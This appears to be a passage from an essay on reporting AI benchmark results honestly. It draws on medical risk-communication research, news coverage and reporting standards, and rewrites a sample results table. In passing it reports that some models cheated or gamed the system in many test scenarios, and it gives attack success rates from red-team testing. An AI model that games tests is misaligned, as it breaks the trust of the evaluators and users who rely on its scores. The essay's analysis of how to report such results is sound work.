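Medical researchers have tested how people interpret relative and absolute figures. If a drug reduces the risk of a heart attack from 2% to 1%, a leaflet could describe this as a 50% relative reduction, a one-percentage-point absolute reduction, or one heart attack prevented for every 100 people treated.

Elie Akl and colleagues combined 35 studies comparing ways to present health risks in a 2011 review for Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical evidence. Health professionals and patients understood relative and absolute reductions about equally well, but they judged relative reductions to be larger, by 0.41 standard deviations, and more persuasive, by 0.66. They also understood frequencies, such as "10 in 1,000 people", better than percentages. The reviewers rated the evidence as moderate in quality, and none of the studies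 measured what people did afterward.

One case suggests that relative figures can change behavior too. In 1995, British authorities warned that certain contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The risk had risen from about one in 7,000 women to two in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues cite an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year.

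The usual advice in medicine is to give absolute rates. This works because a clinical trial measures those rates in a known group of patients, though other patients may have different risks. But a benchmark whose prompts were chosen for difficulty doesn't measure how often the model fails in use, whether the result is reported as "failures halved" or "failures fell from 20% to 10%". The percentages may even be more misleading, because they look like failure rates in use.

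A benchmark report should say what each percentage refers to. In a study published in 2005, Gigerenzer and colleagues asked people in five cities what a "30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. Many thought it would rain for 30% of the day or over 30% of the area, but forecasters meant that it rains on 30% of days with such a forecast. A developer can avoid similar confusion by writing "18 of 100 prompts that earlier models had failed" instead of "18%".

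It isn't clear how much of the medical research applies to people who buy AI systems. Patients read about risks to their own health, while procurement specialists compare products for an employer. None of the studies in Akl's review involved policymakers. A developer could test this cheaply by showing one group of buyers full scores, a second group only the differences, and a third group scores with a rate from real use, then asking all three how often they expect the model to fail.

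### What happens when the number travels without its warning?

A warning beside a table doesn't reach people who only read about the scores elsewhere. *Diese KI-Modelle tricksen am häufigsten*, from the Austrian news site Heute, reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 use unfair tricks in more than half of all tasks, but doesn't mention the 25 scenarios or the uncertainty. Heute took the story from another German-language outlet, t3n, which had taken it from TechCrunch.

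Other reports kept more of the context. TechRadar mentioned the 25 scenarios, and Faisal gave the confidence interval and warned that a low cheating score is "no safety certificate". But Faisal also wrote that Gemini 3.8 Flash had gamed the system in 62.8% of scenarios. The score is actually the average share of runs in which the model cheated. A model that cheated in three of every five runs of each scenario would score 60%, even though it cheated in every scenario.

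Faisal also reports that attacks on an Nvidia model succeeded in "94.3% of 15 attempts". This is probably the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, which Gray Swan has reported for other models. If so, and if the attempts were independent, each one would have succeeded about 17% of the time.

News coverage sometimes repeats a report's warnings. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* reported that both companies had called the tests artificial and not necessarily a guide to real use. It also included Anthropic's admission that its set-up might have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

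A larger study of health news suggests that a summary's wording matters. Petroc Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases from British universities with the research behind them and with 668 news stories. When a press release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the related stories did too, compared with 18% when it didn't. The study doesn't prove that the press releases caused the exaggeration, since some findings may be easier to exaggerate. But a causal link is plausible because journalists often work from press releases.

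Developers should write summary sentences that stay true when someone quotes them alone. "The new model is safer" is too broad. A better summary is "On prompts that earlier models had handled badly, the new model gave fewer unsafe answers than the old one," because it specifies which prompts and models the comparison covers. This version is longer, but a journalist who shortens it will at least have seen the qualification.

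Labels can also get lost in a database. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BenchRisk* rates the reliability of 26 benchmarks on a scale from 0 to 1, and the best scores 0.706. But the page's general description says each row is an AI model, and the page identifies rows only by codes, so a visitor could easily mistake 0.706 for the reliability of an unnamed model.

### What reporting standards ask for

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that accompany trained models. A card would describe the model's intended uses, the test data, the uncertainty of the results and any caveats, and give results by group. One example compared two versions of a program that detects toxic comments, with separate results for comments mentioning different groups of people. Readers could therefore see improvements and remaining weaknesses that an average would have hidden.

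Modern model cards don't always follow this example. A reader who wants to know how DeepMind tested the safety of Gemini 3.7 Flash has to consult the card for 3.6 Flash, which refers them to the card for 3.5 Flash.

NIST published voluntary draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until March 31. Its three parts cover choosing benchmarks, running them, and analyzing and reporting the results. According to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, the draft calls for confidence intervals or standard errors and for suitably qualified claims. Princeton University asked NIST to make reliability a separate objective of evaluation so that testers wouldn't treat accuracy as a substitute for it.

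The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers how to run tests. Interpreting the results, which is where readers most need help, is outside its scope.

STREAM, a voluntary standard that researchers proposed in 2025, goes further but covers a narrower area, starting with tests of whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to describe how a test relates to a real threat, how they tried to bring out the model's full ability, how people perform on the same test, and how the results led to their conclusion about risk. When a report compares two versions, the human results let readers compare the newer model with people as well as with the older model.

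The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model and publish a summary when one is needed to assess or reduce serious risks.

The code also lets a developer do less testing, partly on the basis of comparative scores, when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been fully assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no more than negligibly higher than the older one on relevant capability benchmarks, and the developer must know of no other change likely to increase the risk. Comparative scores wouldn't justify less testing if the older model hadn't been assessed, because nobody would have judged its risk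 acceptable.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test was missing, such as the prompt template or the randomness setting. When a developer and an outside tester both reported the same kind of result, the outside testers supplied 16.6% of these details and the developers supplied none. Some of the missing details may be in the original reports but not in the databases that the researchers used, though a reader who relies on those databases would still lack them.

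For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organization had reported a result. When more than one had, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the comparisons. A difference of a few points between two versions is therefore hard to interpret when the scores come from different organizations.

Even complete documentation of every test wouldn't show which dangers the tests missed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and recommends mapping what can't be measured as well as what can. It also calls for better measures of probability, which would bring safety scores closer to the risk estimates engineers use.

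### Rewriting a results table

Suppose the shop buys its assistant from a supplier, which announces an update with this table:

| Test | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Refund accuracy | 90% | 92% |
| Privacy | 80% | 86% |
| Fraud resistance | 95% | 93% |
| **Overall** | **88.3%** | **90.3%** |

The supplier's summary is "The new version is more accurate and safer." A shop owner might conclude that the new version gives away private information in 14% of conversations, or that it is better in every way that matters.

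The supplier could begin a better report by naming the two snapshots, dated August 12 and November 3, 2026, and stating that it ran each once on the same items on November 9, with the same grader. The table would then look like this:

| | Refund amounts | Requests for another customer's address | Messages from people posing as the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choice of items** | 1,000 cases written by staff | 400 messages that fooled a 2025 version | 200 cases written by staff |
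| **Items passed** | Old 900, new 920 | Old 320, new 344 | Old 190, new 186 |
| **Gains and losses** | 50 gained, 30 lost | 40 gained, 16 lost | 6 gained, 10 lost |
| **Change in points (95% interval)** | +2.0 (+0.3 to +3.7) | +6.0 (+2.4 to +9.6) | −2.0 (−5.9 to +1.9) |
| **Failures on real requests** | Old 12, new 9, in a random 2,000 | Old 6, new 5, in a random 20,000 | Not measured |
| **What the result supports** | Better on cases like these, no clear difference in use | Better against hard attempts, no clear difference in use | No clear change, but a fall of almost 6 points is possible |

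To fill in the row on real requests, the supplier ran both snapshots on the same random sample of real requests and had people check the answers. The new version failed on 14% of the hard messages but gave away an address in only 0.025% of the sampled conversations. At 1,000 conversations a day, that is about one leak every four days. The owner might find this rate unacceptable, even though the new version did better than the old one on the hard messages.

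The rewritten table leaves out the overall score, which weighted the three tests equally without regard to the shop's needs and combined a decline in fraud resistance with two gains. The supplier could bring back an average if a customer told it how much each kind of failure costs.

The row on gains and losses shows the shop that 30 refund cases have stopped working. The supplier should describe these cases to its customers, who may have been relying on the old version to handle them.

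A new summary could say: "On the same test cases, the November version got more refunds right and gave away fewer addresses than the August version. We found no clear difference between the two on samples of real requests. We can't rule out that someone posing as the manager could fool the November version more easily."

### Objections

#### Cost

The supplier can provide much of the extra information with little work. It can calculate the gains, losses and intervals from results it already has, and it should know which snapshots it tested and where the items came from. Checking real requests takes longer. At a minute each, a clerk would need about 33 hours to check one snapshot's answers to 2,000 requests. The supplier could reduce the work by checking identical answers only once. If even that is too much work, it can write "not measured" to warn readers not to treat the benchmark score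 as a failure rate.

Reuel and colleagues say that people have seldom adopted documentation that requires them to fill in new forms by hand. Their own system collects most of its information automatically and accepts incomplete records, but it can't retrieve details that the developer never published. For the typical benchmark in their study, only about 11% of the documentation they looked for was available.

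#### Confidentiality

Gray Swan keeps its test items private because publishing them could let them leak into training data, but it still publishes what each score counts. A report can also give item counts, gains, losses and intervals without revealing the items. An independent tester, rather than the developer, can hold the items. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, which PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes as a more rigorous check than conventional public benchmarks.

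Failure rates in real use are harder to publish for commercial reasons. A supplier that admits to five address leaks in 20,000 conversations may get a bad headline, while a rival that never checked gets none. Voluntary standards don't solve this. Large customers or regulators could help by requiring the same figures from every supplier. Otherwise, the most open supplier may lose business to one with a worse product.

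#### Help for attackers

Fraudsters could learn from the rewritten table that posing as the manager might work slightly better than before. They could learn the same thing from the original table, so the interval and the item counts add little risk. The wording of the ten lost items would be much more useful to a fraudster, and the supplier should share it only with customers who need it.

The danger is greater for tests involving weapons or serious cyberattacks, so a developer may have good reason to publish only a broad result and give the details to a government body. The EU code allows for this by combining a full report for the AI Office with a public summary. Outside researchers then can't check the developer's conclusion, so the developer should at least state in the public summary who has seen the evidence.

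#### Length

System cards are already long. The one for GPT-6 Astra covers dozens of tests and has gained appendices on other models and always-on agents since its release. Adding six rows to every result would make it even harder to read. Reuel and colleagues address this by showing the same record in two forms, one for researchers and one for policymakers. A developer could similarly put a short table at the front and the full results in an appendix or data file.

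Some evidence from medicine suggests that a short table can help readers compare options. In a 2009 trial, Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch gave some people drug advertisements with a "facts box", a table of how often benefits and side effects occurred with and without each drug. Others saw the same advertisements with the usual small print. Given two heartburn drugs to choose between, 68% of those with the facts box said they would take the more effective one, compared with 31% of the others.

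A heartburn drug has only a few outcomes that most patients care about, so it is fairly clear what belongs in the box. An AI developer has to choose from dozens of tests, and if it chooses after seeing the results, it can pick the ones that favor the new version. The developer should therefore choose the tests before running them, use the same ones for each version, and explain any change.
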